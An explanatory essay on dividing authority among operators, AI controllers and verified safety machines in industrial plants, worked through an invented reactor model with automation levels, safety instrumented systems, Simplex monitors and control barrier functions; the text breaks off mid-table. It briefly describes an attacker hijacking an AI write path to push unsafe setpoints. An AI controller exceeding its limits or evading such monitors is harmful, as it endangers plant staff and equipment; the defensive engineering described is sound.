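# How control theory divides authority between operators and AI in industrial systems

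## Feedback loops, plant layers and the places where AI can act

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer a physical system by measuring what it does and acting on the measurement. Thermostats and cruise controls rely on it, as do refineries, waterworks, power grids and food factories on a much larger scale. The hardware and software that monitor and control equipment in these industrial settings are called operational technology, or OT. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, stresses that OT differs from office computing because its logic directly affects the physical world, so a wrong instruction can injure people or wreck machinery. Engineers also use the term cyber-physical systems for systems in which computers and a physical process act on each other through sensors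 and actuators.

For decades the components that chose commands in such plants were mostly simple enough for an engineer to write out on a page. Some plants now use an AI controller instead, a learned component that chooses target values or commands. It may be a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or an agent built on a language model. This raises the question of who or what has authority, the power to decide which command reaches the equipment at a given moment. Authority can belong to a human operator, the AI controller, or a simpler machine whose behaviour engineers have verified. An override occurs when an operator replaces the AI controller's command with another, and a handover is any transfer of authority, in either direction. The physical process keeps running throughout, so a reactor, for example, goes on heating while authority is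 being settled.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop can keep a tank at a constant temperature. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller, usually a small program in an industrial computer, compares the measurement with the target value, called the setpoint, and computes a command from the difference. An actuator, such as a steam valve, carries out the command. The temperature changes and the sensor measures it again, which closes the loop.

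The alternative is open-loop control, where the valve follows a fixed recipe and nobody checks the result. This works until something changes, such as when colder feed arrives or scale builds up on a heating coil. Control engineers call these outside changes disturbances. A feedback controller can correct for disturbances its designer never thought of, because it responds to the effect without having to identify the cause.

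Real loops fall short of this picture in two ways that matter for authority. The first is delay. A temperature probe inside a thick metal sleeve shows the temperature from some minutes ago, and a valve takes time to move. The second is saturation, which occurs when a valve is fully open and cannot open further, however large the error.

A feedback loop must be stable to work, meaning that a deviation caused by a disturbance dies out instead of growing. Feedback can stabilise a process that would run away by itself. It can also destabilise a stable one, most often through delay, because a controller working from old measurements keeps correcting after the error has gone, overshoots, and then corrects too late in the other direction.

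### A reactor in one equation

A small invented plant makes all this concrete. It is a heated reactor, and it obeys

dx/dt = 0.1x + u

Here x is the deviation of the temperature from its normal operating value, in °C, and t is time in minutes. The command u is the net heating or cooling that the controller adds, in °C per minute, and is limited to between -2 (full cooling) and +2 (full heating). The term 0.1x represents heat from a reaction that runs faster as it gets hotter. At x = 25 the plant trips, meaning a protective system shuts it down.

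With u = 0 the solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^(0.1t), so any deviation doubles about every 7 minutes. A reactor that starts one degree too warm trips in 32 minutes, and one that starts five degrees too warm trips in 16. The deviation would stay at zero only if it started at exactly zero, which doesn't happen in a real reactor.

If the controller applies u = -0.3x, cooling in proportion to the excess, then dx/dt = 0.1x - 0.3x = -0.2x, and the deviation halves about every 3.5 minutes. A reactor that starts 5 °C too hot is 0.7 °C too hot ten minutes later. The factor 0.3 is the controller's gain. Any gain above 0.1 would more than offset the self-heating, and 0.3 leaves some margin.

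Saturation limits this. Above x = 6.7 the rule requires more cooling than the plant has, and the controller can only apply u = -2. The equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x - 2, so the temperature still falls as long as x is below 20. At 20, which is 5 °C below the alarm, full cooling exactly cancels the self-heating. Above 20 the temperature rises whatever the controller does. A reactor at x = 21 with its cooling fully on reaches the trip in another 16 minutes. The protective system therefore needs some means of its own, such as cutting off the feed.

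A steady disturbance of 0.5 °C per minute, say from warmer feed, leaves the reactor 2.5 °C above its target, because a purely proportional rule produces cooling only when there is an error. Engineers usually correct this by adding integral action, a term that accumulates past error until the offset disappears. The accumulated total is a form of memory, and it can cause problems when authority is transferred.

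If the controller uses a measurement more than about 4.4 minutes old, the rule u = -0.3x no longer stabilises the reactor, and the temperature swings more and more widely. Raising the gain from 0.3 to 1 makes the controller more aggressive and reduces the tolerable delay to about 1.5 minutes.

### The layers of a plant

A real plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops, and engineers stack them in layers. The fast automatic loops that hold measured values at their setpoints make up regulatory control. In supervisory control, the layer above, a person or a machine monitors those loops and changes their setpoints or modes. Each layer works more slowly than the one beneath it. In the reactor, the rule u = -0.3x is regulatory control, and choosing the target temperature is supervisory control.

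These layers are usually described with the Purdue model, which sorts an industrial company's systems into numbered levels, from valves at the bottom to the business network at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in several countries, lists example uses of AI at each level.

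| Purdue level | What sits there | Example AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
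| 3, site-wide supervision | Production management systems and archives of plant data | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Ordinary company IT | Workflow improvement and analysis of plant data, including by language models and agents |

Level 2 has two main kinds of control-room system. A distributed control system (DCS) typically runs a single site such as a refinery, while a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system typically gathers data from scattered equipment such as pumping stations. The boundaries between levels are rough. For example, a DCS runs many regulatory loops as well as displaying them.

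Operators work at level 2, mostly through the screens. They change setpoints, acknowledge alarms, and can switch a loop from automatic to manual and move the valve directly. NIST recommends that a damaged plant be able to step down from full automation to "emergency operation", with operators more involved, and then to "manual operation", with no automation.

It is doubtful that many plants could stay at that bottom step for long. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a survey of 696 industrial practitioners by SANS, a cybersecurity training and research organisation. Only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central control systems. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. Losing the whole control room is much more disruptive than switching off one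 AI optimiser, so these figures do not measure how well operators could override an AI controller. Given these figures, though, it is unsafe to assume that every automatic system has a practised operator ready to take over.

The safety instrumented system is deliberately kept separate from this stack of ordinary controls. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement reaches its limit. In the reactor, it is the trip at x = 25. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such plants.

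### Advising, writing setpoints, moving actuators

What an AI component can do to the equipment matters more than the level at which it runs. An advisory AI system shows a recommendation on a screen, and a person decides whether to act on it. Most of the uses in the table above are advisory. An AI system that writes setpoints changes the target of a regulatory loop, and the loop calculates the valve movements. An AI system that moves actuators replaces the regulatory loop and chooses u itself, minute by minute or faster.

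The reactor shows how much these last two arrangements differ. Suppose the regulatory loop accepts a setpoint r, measured like x from the normal operating temperature, and applies u = -0.3(x - r) - 0.1r. The final term is the steady cooling the reactor needs to stay at r, and with r = 0 the rule reduces to the earlier u = -0.3x. For a modest r, the temperature settles smoothly at the new target. Now suppose the AI controller sets r = 22. This might look harmless because it is below the trip at 25, but holding the reactor there would require u = -2.2, which is more cooling than the plant can supply. Starting from x = 0, the temperature passes 20, the point of no return, after about 13 minutes, and the plant trips after about 32.

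If the AI controller moves the actuator directly and holds u at +2, the reactor passes 20 in 7 minutes and trips in 8.

The two errors also need different protection. A rule that rejects any setpoint above 10 would have stopped the first error. Barring disturbances and broken sensors, the loop would then keep the reactor within its limits at any setpoint the rule allowed. No comparable rule works for the actuator, because u = +2 is a legitimate command that a cold reactor needs. Holding it too long at the wrong temperature is dangerous, so a useful check has to consider the plant's current state and predict the command's effect. Giving an AI controller the setpoint and leaving the valve to a conventional loop therefore does restrict the AI's authority, but it protects a plant much less if there are no setpoint limits.

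An AI system that only advises has the least formal authority, but its influence depends on what the operator does with the advice. If the operator accepts every recommendation without checking it, the AI system in effect chooses the setpoints and the operator only enters them.

### How far AI already reaches

SANS asked industrial organisations about this in a second survey in 2026, separate from the one on manual operation. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational AI deployments, 26% could send data or commands into the control systems, usually through the cloud. Another 26% of answers were "unsure".

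The two 26% figures are shares of deployments, not of all industrial plants. If each organisation in the 37% had one deployment, and pilots resembled finished systems, about 10% of organisations would have AI with write access, or about 19% if all the unsure ones had it too. Both assumptions are shaky, so these numbers give only a sense of scale.

There are other reasons to treat the survey figure with care. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announced the results, describes cloud-connected AI systems with "write-back access to control systems", but neither it nor Help Net Security gives the number of respondents or the exact question. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, presented the findings with a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor with an interest in the subject. Write access is also broader than authority. The figure does not separate setpoints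 from valve commands, or systems that act alone from systems that write only after a person clicks "accept". It does support the limited claim that AI has a path into the controls in a meaningful minority of deployments.

The way these systems are put together helps explain the "unsure" answers. According to Help Net Security, they typically involve the supplier of the AI platform, the company that hosts it in the cloud, and the maker of the control equipment. The survey report found that none of these parties documents whether the combined system can send commands. AI also arrives inside products that plants already own. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* notes that DCS and SCADA systems now embed AI to help solve process control problems. A plant may therefore acquire an AI component through an upgrade without anyone deciding how much authority it should have.

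Another survey supports this. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly affect the physical process, safety systems or keeping the plant running. Two security vendors sponsored the research, which focused mainly on AI for cyber defence, so it provides little evidence about process control itself. Still, an organisation that has never made such a map would struggle to say who holds authority over its equipment.

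Hoffman worries that an attacker could compromise the write path and push a setpoint beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or change it faster than the process can absorb. An uncompromised AI controller with a bad model could do the same, as the reactor with r = 22 shows. According to Help Net Security, he recommends that plants check AI-generated setpoints against equipment specifications, just as control systems already check the values operators enter. He would also add checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside equipment limits, cap the rate of change and flag anything outside the normal operating range, and he would have a person sign off on safety-related changes. Most of this is old engineering practice applied to a new source of commands. It leaves largely unsettled who has final authority, because both the person signing off and the automatic checks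 are given the final decision, and they can disagree.

### Four answers

Engineers and researchers have given four main answers to the question of who should hold authority. The first is that the human operator should make the final decision, because a person is responsible for the plant and may notice what its designers failed to foresee. The second gives final control to a simple verified machine, which blocks or replaces any command that could take the plant outside its limits. The third, from other control theorists, is to share authority between the operator and the AI controller, or move it between them according to a running calculation of what each can safely do. The fourth is that engineers should design the whole control structure, including its people, procedures and flows of information, so that unsafe commands do not arise or do not reach the plant, rather than start by dividing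 tasks between human and machine.

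## The case for giving the operator the last word

Engineers who want the operator to make the final decision usually start from a theory of supervisory control that the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan began to develop in the 1960s. Sheridan compared the operator of an automated plant to a department head, and the plant's computers to the staff. The head gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed work and report back in summary.

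*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, uses "supervisory control" in a narrower sense, in which the supervisor is always a person. One or more people set the starting conditions of the computer that closes the loop, adjust the computer from time to time and receive information from it.

They break the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. On the reactor, the operator decides that the next batch should run 5 °C warmer than normal, enters r = 5, then watches the temperature settle and trims r if needed. If the temperature keeps climbing, the operator switches to manual and applies full cooling. Finally, the operator notes that this feed runs hot. These steps form loops that run at different speeds. Monitoring and trimming repeat at short intervals,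 an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons feed into new plans more slowly still. The regulatory loop keeps correcting the temperature throughout, even while the operator is looking at something else.

The power to intervene gives the operator the last word. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example, a lift attendant sees a passenger about to enter and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing.

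Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, also separated two jobs a computer can do for the supervisor. A decision aid answers questions and gives advice, like a research staff, while a controller carries out commands, like a production staff. An AI that recommends setpoints is clearly a decision aid. An AI that writes setpoints fits the scheme less well, because it gives the instructions, which Sheridan left to the person, and does much of the planning behind them. Supervisors can still intervene, but they no longer take the steps from which they used to learn what to expect from the plant.

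### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale of automation. The scale runs as follows when applied to the choice of the reactor's setpoint.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator chooses r without help |
| 2 | The AI system lists all the options |
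| 3 | The AI system narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The AI system recommends one value |
| 5 | The AI system recommends one value and enters it if the operator approves |
| 6 | The AI system enters its value unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The AI system enters its value, then informs the operator |
| 8 | The AI system enters its value and informs the operator only on request |
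| 9 | The AI system enters its value and itself determines whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | The AI system chooses and enters r, and the operator has no part in it |

Up to level 5, nothing changes until the operator acts. At level 6, the AI system goes ahead unless the operator objects, and from level 7 the operator can only correct a change the system has already made. Even that requires a working override, and the scale does not record whether the plant has one.

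A single number also can't show that a system fully automates the reading of sensors but none of the decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages and gives each its own level. The ten levels describe decisions and actions, so a rough "low" or "high" is enough for the two earlier stages. The scheme classifies two AI systems for the reactor as follows.

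| Stage | AI setpoint advisor | AI setpoint writer |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: it collects and filters the readings | High: the same |
| Analysing information | High: it predicts temperature and yield for different values of r | High: the same |
| Deciding | Level 4: it recommends one value | Level 7: it selects the value |
| Acting | Level 1: the operator types the value in | Level 7: it writes the value to the loop and the screen then shows the change |

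If the advisor's screen has an "accept" button that sends the value to the loop, its level for acting rises to 5.

The two systems differ only in the last two stages, which limits the operator's value as an independent check. The operator judges the advisor's recommendation using readings filtered by the same software and predictions made by it, so an error in the analysis can both lead to a bad recommendation and mislead the operator reviewing it. As a partial remedy, CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

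An advisor can also leave more of the decision to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which it calls the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission grid operator's control room. GridOptions presents a range of options with evidence for and against each, which puts it at about level 2 or 3. The rationale is that people who can only accept or reject a single recommendation tend to rely on it too much or too little. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for grid companies, say the design reduces both problems, but they give no measurements of how operators used it.

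### How control theory models the operator

Levels and stages of automation describe a division of labour. Control theory can go further and treat the person as a component of the control loop, with a gain and a delay. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a short history of the field, covers this approach alongside levels of automation. The central result of the control-theory approach came from research on pilots.

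In the basic experiment that McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, describe, a person watches a display that shows only the error between a wandering target and the response of some system, and moves a control to keep the error small. The experimenters then change the system. If it responds to the control by moving at a steady rate, the person moves the control in proportion to the error. If it responds by accelerating, the person reacts to how fast the error is changing. People adapt so well that person and system together behave in much the same way in each case. McRuer and Krendel write the combination as

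Y_p(jω)·Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c·e^(-jωτ)/(jω)

Y_p stands for the person and Y_c for the system under control. The formula gives the open loop's response to an error that oscillates at frequency ω, in radians per second. Its magnitude is the strength of the response, its angle is the lag, and j is the square root of -1. τ is the person's effective delay. At the crossover frequency ω_c, the response and the error are the same size. Feedback works well far below that frequency and has almost no effect far above it, so the behaviour near ω_c determines whether the loop is stable.

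At ω = ω_c the magnitude is 1, so a swing comes back from its trip round the loop at full strength. The division by j delays it by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the person's delay adds another ω_c·τ. If the total lag reached half a cycle, π radians, each correction would arrive just in time to reinforce the next swing, and the oscillation would never die out. The distance from that limit is the phase margin:

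phase margin = π - (π/2 + ω_c·τ) = π/2 - ω_c·τ

For a crossover frequency ω_c of 3 rad/s and a delay τ of 0.3 s, the phase margin is 1.57 - (3 × 0.3) = 0.67 radians, or about 38°. A person who reacts more strongly to errors raises ω_c, which reduces the margin. With the same delay, the margin falls to zero at about 5.2 rad/s.

The delay depends on the task. For one subject, McRuer and Krendel estimated it at 0.14 seconds with a system that moved at a steady rate and 0.43 seconds with one that accelerated, so having to anticipate adds delay. These figures are approximate, because they came from sliding recorded traces over each other by eye.

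The reactor has the same mathematical form as one of the unstable systems in the experiments, so comparing the two shows how little the model applies to a control room. If an operator controls the reactor by hand with the rule u = -0.3x, the crossover frequency is about 0.28 radians per minute, more than 600 times lower than the pilot's 3 rad/s. A reaction delay of 0.3 seconds then reduces the phase margin by less than a tenth of a degree.

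How often the operator reads the temperature matters far more. If the operator reads it every T minutes, sets u = -0.3x and holds that setting until the next reading, the deviation is multiplied by 3 - 2e^(0.1T) between readings. It shrinks only if T is below about 7 minutes. At 8 minutes, it changes sign and grows by 45% each time, until the heating or cooling reaches its limit. The crossover model has no term for T, which depends on the alarms and on the operator's other tasks.

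A supervisor doesn't usually steer the temperature. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". Much of the work is responding to sudden events, such as an alarm or a pump failure. MathWorks, which sells a software version of the crossover model, warns that the model is not valid for discrete inputs such as a step. The supervisor also chooses the goal, whereas the person in the tracking experiment is given one.

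Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that no single or simple model of supervisory control was adequate at the time. An engineer can calculate how much delay a pilot's control loop will tolerate, but there is no comparable formula for a person who oversees forty loops and an AI optimiser. The case for giving that person the last word therefore cannot rest on a stability margin.

### The position in current guidance

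CISA's December 2025 guidance, published with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, takes a cautious version of this position. It advises plants to limit active AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI systems may be too slow for some processes. It also recommends setting thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for instance when AI output falls below a required standard of performance or safety. It holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning protection against physical harm.

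CISA suggests putting an advisory system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. It also wants vendor contracts to specify when the plant can switch off embedded AI features.

On the reactor, a plant could apply this advice by requiring the operator to approve every new value of r, which is level 5. It could also return the loop to r = 0 whenever the AI system's temperature forecast has been wrong by more than 2 °C for ten minutes. The 2 °C and ten-minute figures are invented, since CISA gives none, and compliance with the guidance is voluntary. The second rule shows that the guidance does not rely on the operator alone, because a simple automatic loop takes over at the threshold, possibly before anyone in the control room has made a decision.

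CISA's reason for adding this protection is that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them when AI directly influences control. With the AI controller that sets r = 22, an operator who next looks at the screen ten minutes later finds the reactor 18 °C above normal and about three minutes from the point of no return. With an AI controller that held the actuator at full heating, the reactor would already have tripped. A right to override helps little in the second case, and in the first, how much it helps depends on how fast a person can take over.

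Approval in advance avoids this problem but can require too many decisions. An AI system that proposes a new setpoint every minute would need 480 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and few people would examine the four-hundredth as carefully as the first. CISA proposes intervention points instead, where a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state brings the operator in. This reduces the number of decisions, but someone has to foresee which situations should trigger them.

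### Context and accountability

The strongest argument for giving the operator the last word is that people in a plant know things that no model of it contains. Suppose a maintenance crew has refitted the reactor's temperature probe, and the probe now reads 7 °C too low. The AI system raises the setpoint r to 10, the highest value allowed. The regulatory loop works from the false reading and drives the real temperature towards 20.5, past the point of no return at 20. The command passes the limit check, and the AI system's forecasts miss the danger because they rely on the same probe. An operator who signed the crew's work permit that morning has a reason to distrust the reading and reject the change.

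More careful design, such as adding a second probe, would deal with this fault, but supporters of operator authority reply that the next unexpected fault will be a different one. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*, treat the plant's decisions as shared among the designer, the operator and the automatic controller. The designer contributes responses planned years in advance, and Rasmussen and Goodstein argue against trying to make that planning ever more complete.

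Sheridan gives a mathematical reason for the same caution. If a model assigns a possibility zero probability, no later evidence can raise it, because updating multiplies the probability, and zero times anything is zero. A model without a category for "someone refitted the probe" will attribute the odd readings to something else. People have such blind spots too, but an operator can walk over to the reactor or telephone the crew.

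Sheridan and Hennessy reported the prevailing belief that a human supervisor was far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances. Their two reasons were that nobody could write down the plant's equations in such circumstances and that nobody could state exactly what the controller should aim for. The first reason has weakened since 1984. A learned controller does not need an engineer to write out the equations, and a language-model agent can read a maintenance log if it has access. The second reason has held up better. Whether to sacrifice a batch to spare an ageing pump depends on what the company values, so more sensor data will not settle it.

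Accountability is a separate argument, and it would hold even if the AI system had better technical judgement. When something goes wrong, investigators can ask an operator to explain a decision, and an employer or a court can hold the operator, but not the AI system, to account. European law will also require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But holding operators to account is fair only if they have enough information and time to decide differently. An operator who relies on the AI system's own analysis when approving its recommendations may be blamed for an error that nobody in that position could have found.

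Both arguments also depend on operators using their authority when they should. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. They cite a 1982 study by Wood in which relatively inexperienced operators could hand a task to a computer algorithm. Some chose the algorithm even though they had evidence that they could do the job better and faster themselves. CISA adds that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills an override requires.

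### What the levels leave undecided

Critics of this tradition object that levels of automation describe designs but don't help anyone choose among them. The classification puts the reactor's setpoint advisor at level 4 for decision-making and the system that writes setpoints directly at level 7, but a plant manager learns little from those numbers about which to buy.

Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model as a basis for that choice. A designer should first ask how each option affects the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. The answers can conflict. A setpoint writer relieves a busy operator of routine work, which also leaves the operator less aware of what the reactor is doing. The model has no rule for weighing one effect against the other, so the designer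 needs evidence about how large each would be in the specific plant.

That evidence is in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, a co-author of the 2013 history, doubt that levels of automation predict much in real operating environments. All three agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should study the problems that designers of real control rooms face rather than constrained, artificial situations.

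The levels also leave out setpoint limits. An AI system that can write any value to the reactor and one that cannot go above r = 10 are both at level 7, although the first is far more dangerous.

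## The case for giving a verified machine the last word

A rule that rejects any setpoint above r = 10 is a small machine with authority over the AI controller. It would reject a setpoint of 12 without any information about why the AI chose it. Some control engineers want machines like this to have final authority over a plant. They argue that neither a person nor a neural network comes with a proof of how it will behave, but an engineer can prove properties of a few lines of logic, so those lines should determine which commands are too dangerous to carry out.

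### The safety instrumented system

The oldest form of this idea is the safety instrumented system, which trips the reactor at x = 25. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009) reproduces the 2003 text of IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants. It describes them as combining sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as shut-off valves. In the reactor these could be a second temperature probe, a small separate computer and a valve that cuts off the feed. Neither the operator nor the ordinary controls command this equipment in normal operation.

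By default, the standard requires the plant to have a manual trip, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic solver. Once the system has tripped, it must hold the plant in the safe state until someone resets it. An operator can therefore always stop the reactor, but can't keep it running past the limit unless the designers have provided a bypass.

IEC 61511 treats the safety instrumented system as one of several protection layers, independent mechanisms that each reduce risk. Other layers include relief valves and alarms with a trained response. Suppose the ordinary controls would send the reactor towards a runaway once every ten years, and the company will tolerate a runaway only once in 10,000 years. Together, the layers must reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000. If the alarm and the operator's response contribute a factor of 5 and the safety instrumented system's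 automatic trip contributes a factor of 200, the company meets its target, because 5 × 200 = 1,000.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the trip share the probe that reads 7 °C too low, one fault delays both, and the trip acts at a true temperature of 32 °C. Designers must therefore assess common-cause failures, such as material plugging both the relief valves and the sensors.

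The standard allows companies to claim only limited protection from ordinary control systems. Unless a company builds its control system to the safety standard, it can claim only that the system reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. An analyst also may not assume that such a system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The standard allows so little partly because a part of the control system may have started the accident. The same limits apply to an AI controller that runs in the ordinary control system, however well it did in tests.

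SIST's *EN 61511-1* (2017), the Slovenian publication of the European standard, replaced the older text with a 2016 revision. The *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes the same ceiling of 10 and a limit of two items that analysts may claim for the control system in any one accident scenario.

This arrangement makes safety less dependent on the AI controller, but some dependence remains. The calculation above assumed one demand on the protection layers every ten years. If the AI controller sent the reactor towards a runaway every year, the same layers would allow a runaway once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. Designers must state the demand rate they assume, but a newly trained controller has no operating record from which to estimate one.

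Older safety systems are typically isolated from the ordinary controls, but integrated systems are increasingly common, according to slides by the 61508 Association (2023). In integrated systems, suppliers use measures such as separate processors and diverse software to keep the safety functions independent. In a conference paper on process safety, de Salis describes commercial pressure to use the same controllers for both safety and ordinary control. Any weakness in the separation between the two is more serious when an AI component has write access to the ordinary controls.

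Even a perfectly separate trip can only stop production, and some processes have no safe way to stop. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a safe state may exist only while something continuously controls the process.

### Simplex

Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for plants that need to keep running. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace it to the problem of trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. Simplex combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. On the reactor, with an AI controller moving the actuator, each cycle would go as follows.

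1. The AI controller proposes a value of u.
2. The monitor predicts how hot the reactor will be by the time a switch could take effect.
3. If the fallback controller could still recover the reactor from that temperature, the monitor passes the AI controller's command to the actuator.
4. Otherwise the monitor disconnects the AI controller, and the fallback controller takes over.
5. When the reactor is well inside its limits again, the monitor can return authority to the AI controller.

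The rule u = -0.3x would be the fallback. It may produce less than the AI controller when things go well, but an engineer can work out on paper what it will do.

Sha (2008) illustrates the principle, which he calls "using simplicity to control complexity", with a program that sorts lists. An untrusted component sorts the list quickly, and a checker examines the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but verified method sorts the list instead. The whole system is provably correct with any fast component, including, Sha points out, a human. The verified method also guarantees a minimum speed.

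A plant is harder to protect than a sorting program, which can discard a wrong list and start again. Ten minutes of heating in a reactor can't be undone that way, so the monitor has to act before the damage is done. This requires calculating how far conditions in the reactor can drift and still be brought back under control.

Running several different AI controllers and taking a vote would not remove the need for a trusted fallback. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise Sha's finding that diversity can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that can maintain the critical functions matters more than diversity.

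### Deriving the recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which some available control action can still keep the plant within its limits. On the hot side of the reactor, it ends at the point of no return, x = 20, where 0.1x - 2 = 0. A monitor that switched to the fallback controller only at the trip temperature of 25 would switch too late for that controller to recover the plant.

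A fallback controller may do worse than the best available action. Its region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the plant back to normal. The rule u = -0.3x reaches full cooling at x = 6.7, so it recovers the reactor from any temperature between 6.7 and 20. A fallback limited to half cooling, u = -1, could not recover the reactor once x reached 10.

Switching also takes time. Suppose the AI controller demands full heating and the switch takes 6 seconds, or 0.1 minutes. Near x = 20 the temperature rises at 0.1 × 20 + 2 = 4 °C per minute, so it gains about 0.4 °C before the cooling starts. The monitor must therefore begin the switch by the time x reaches about 19.6, or 16.2 if the switch takes a full minute.

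These thresholds are the latest points at which switching can work, so a sensible engineer would set the switch lower. If the fallback takes over at 19.99, the reactor takes more than an hour to cool to 6.7, and a small disturbance could push it beyond recovery. If the feed can add up to 0.5 °C per minute, full cooling works only below x = 15, and a 6-second switch must act by 14.6. Each allowance for delay or disturbance narrows the range in which the AI controller may operate.

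### Control barrier functions

A monitor can also correct the AI controller's command without disconnecting it. A safety filter does this, and one way to build a filter is with a control barrier function. The engineer chooses a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the reactor, h = 20 - x gives the distance from the point of no return. The filter then enforces

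dh/dt ≥ -γh

The constant γ limits how fast h, the reactor's remaining distance to the edge, may shrink. With γ = 0.2, h may fall by at most 20% of its current value per minute, so the maximum speed of approach drops as the reactor nears the edge.

The rate of change of h is -(0.1x + u). Substituting this and rearranging gives a limit on the command:

u ≤ 0.2(20 - x) - 0.1x

At x = 15 the limit is 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, so if the AI controller requests +1, the filter sends -0.5. The temperature still rises, but at 1 °C per minute instead of 2.5. Below x = 6.7 the limit is above +2, so the filter leaves every request unchanged. At x = 20 the limit is -2, which is exactly the lowest input the plant can deliver.

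With a single actuator, the filter takes the smaller of two numbers. With several, it solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

The guarantee depends on choosing h correctly. An engineer who set h = 25 - x, using the trip temperature, would get the limit u ≤ 0.2(25 - x) - 0.1x. At x = 20 this allows u = -1, which lets the temperature rise past the point of no return. By 23.3 the formula requires more cooling than the plant has. The error is easy to see in a plant with one variable, but for a nonlinear system with limited actuators, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a valid barrier function as an open problem.

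### Looking ahead

Reachability analysis calculates every state a plant could reach within a given time. If the reactor is at x = 10 and the AI controller may choose any command, the temperature will be between 8.9 and 13.2 after one minute and between 6.5 and 20.5 after three. A monitor can therefore let the AI controller run without intervening for the next minute, but not for the next three. Engineers can also run the calculation backwards from the trip temperature to find all the states in which the plant is already lost, which for the reactor are again those above 20.

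Larger plants make the calculation much harder. When several variables interact, the set of reachable states has a curved, irregular shape, so the computer encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. The box includes states the plant can't reach, and this overestimate grows with every step of the calculation. Jäger and colleagues note that this makes monitors intervene too early, and that calculating a tighter enclosure for a nonlinear system usually takes too long to do while the plant is operating.

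In each cycle, a predictive safety filter looks for one safe backup plan instead of calculating every possible future. It chooses the command closest to the AI controller's request that still leaves a plan for keeping the plant within its limits and bringing it to a state where the fallback can hold it. Suppose the filter runs once a minute on the reactor, and its backup plan is full cooling. At x = 15 it would allow a request for +2, because the temperature would be 18.7 a minute later and full cooling could still keep it within limits. At x = 17 it would cut the same request to about +1.2. This filter restricts the AI controller less than the barrier function does, but it has to solve a planning problem on time in every cycle.

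### Switching or filtering

The mechanisms behave quite differently if the system starts at x = 0 and the AI controller holds u = +2. In this comparison, the switch takes 6 seconds and triggers at 18.

| Mechanism | When it first acts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | After 6.4 minutes, at x = 18 | The fallback applies full cooling; the temperature peaks at about 18.4 and returns towards normal |
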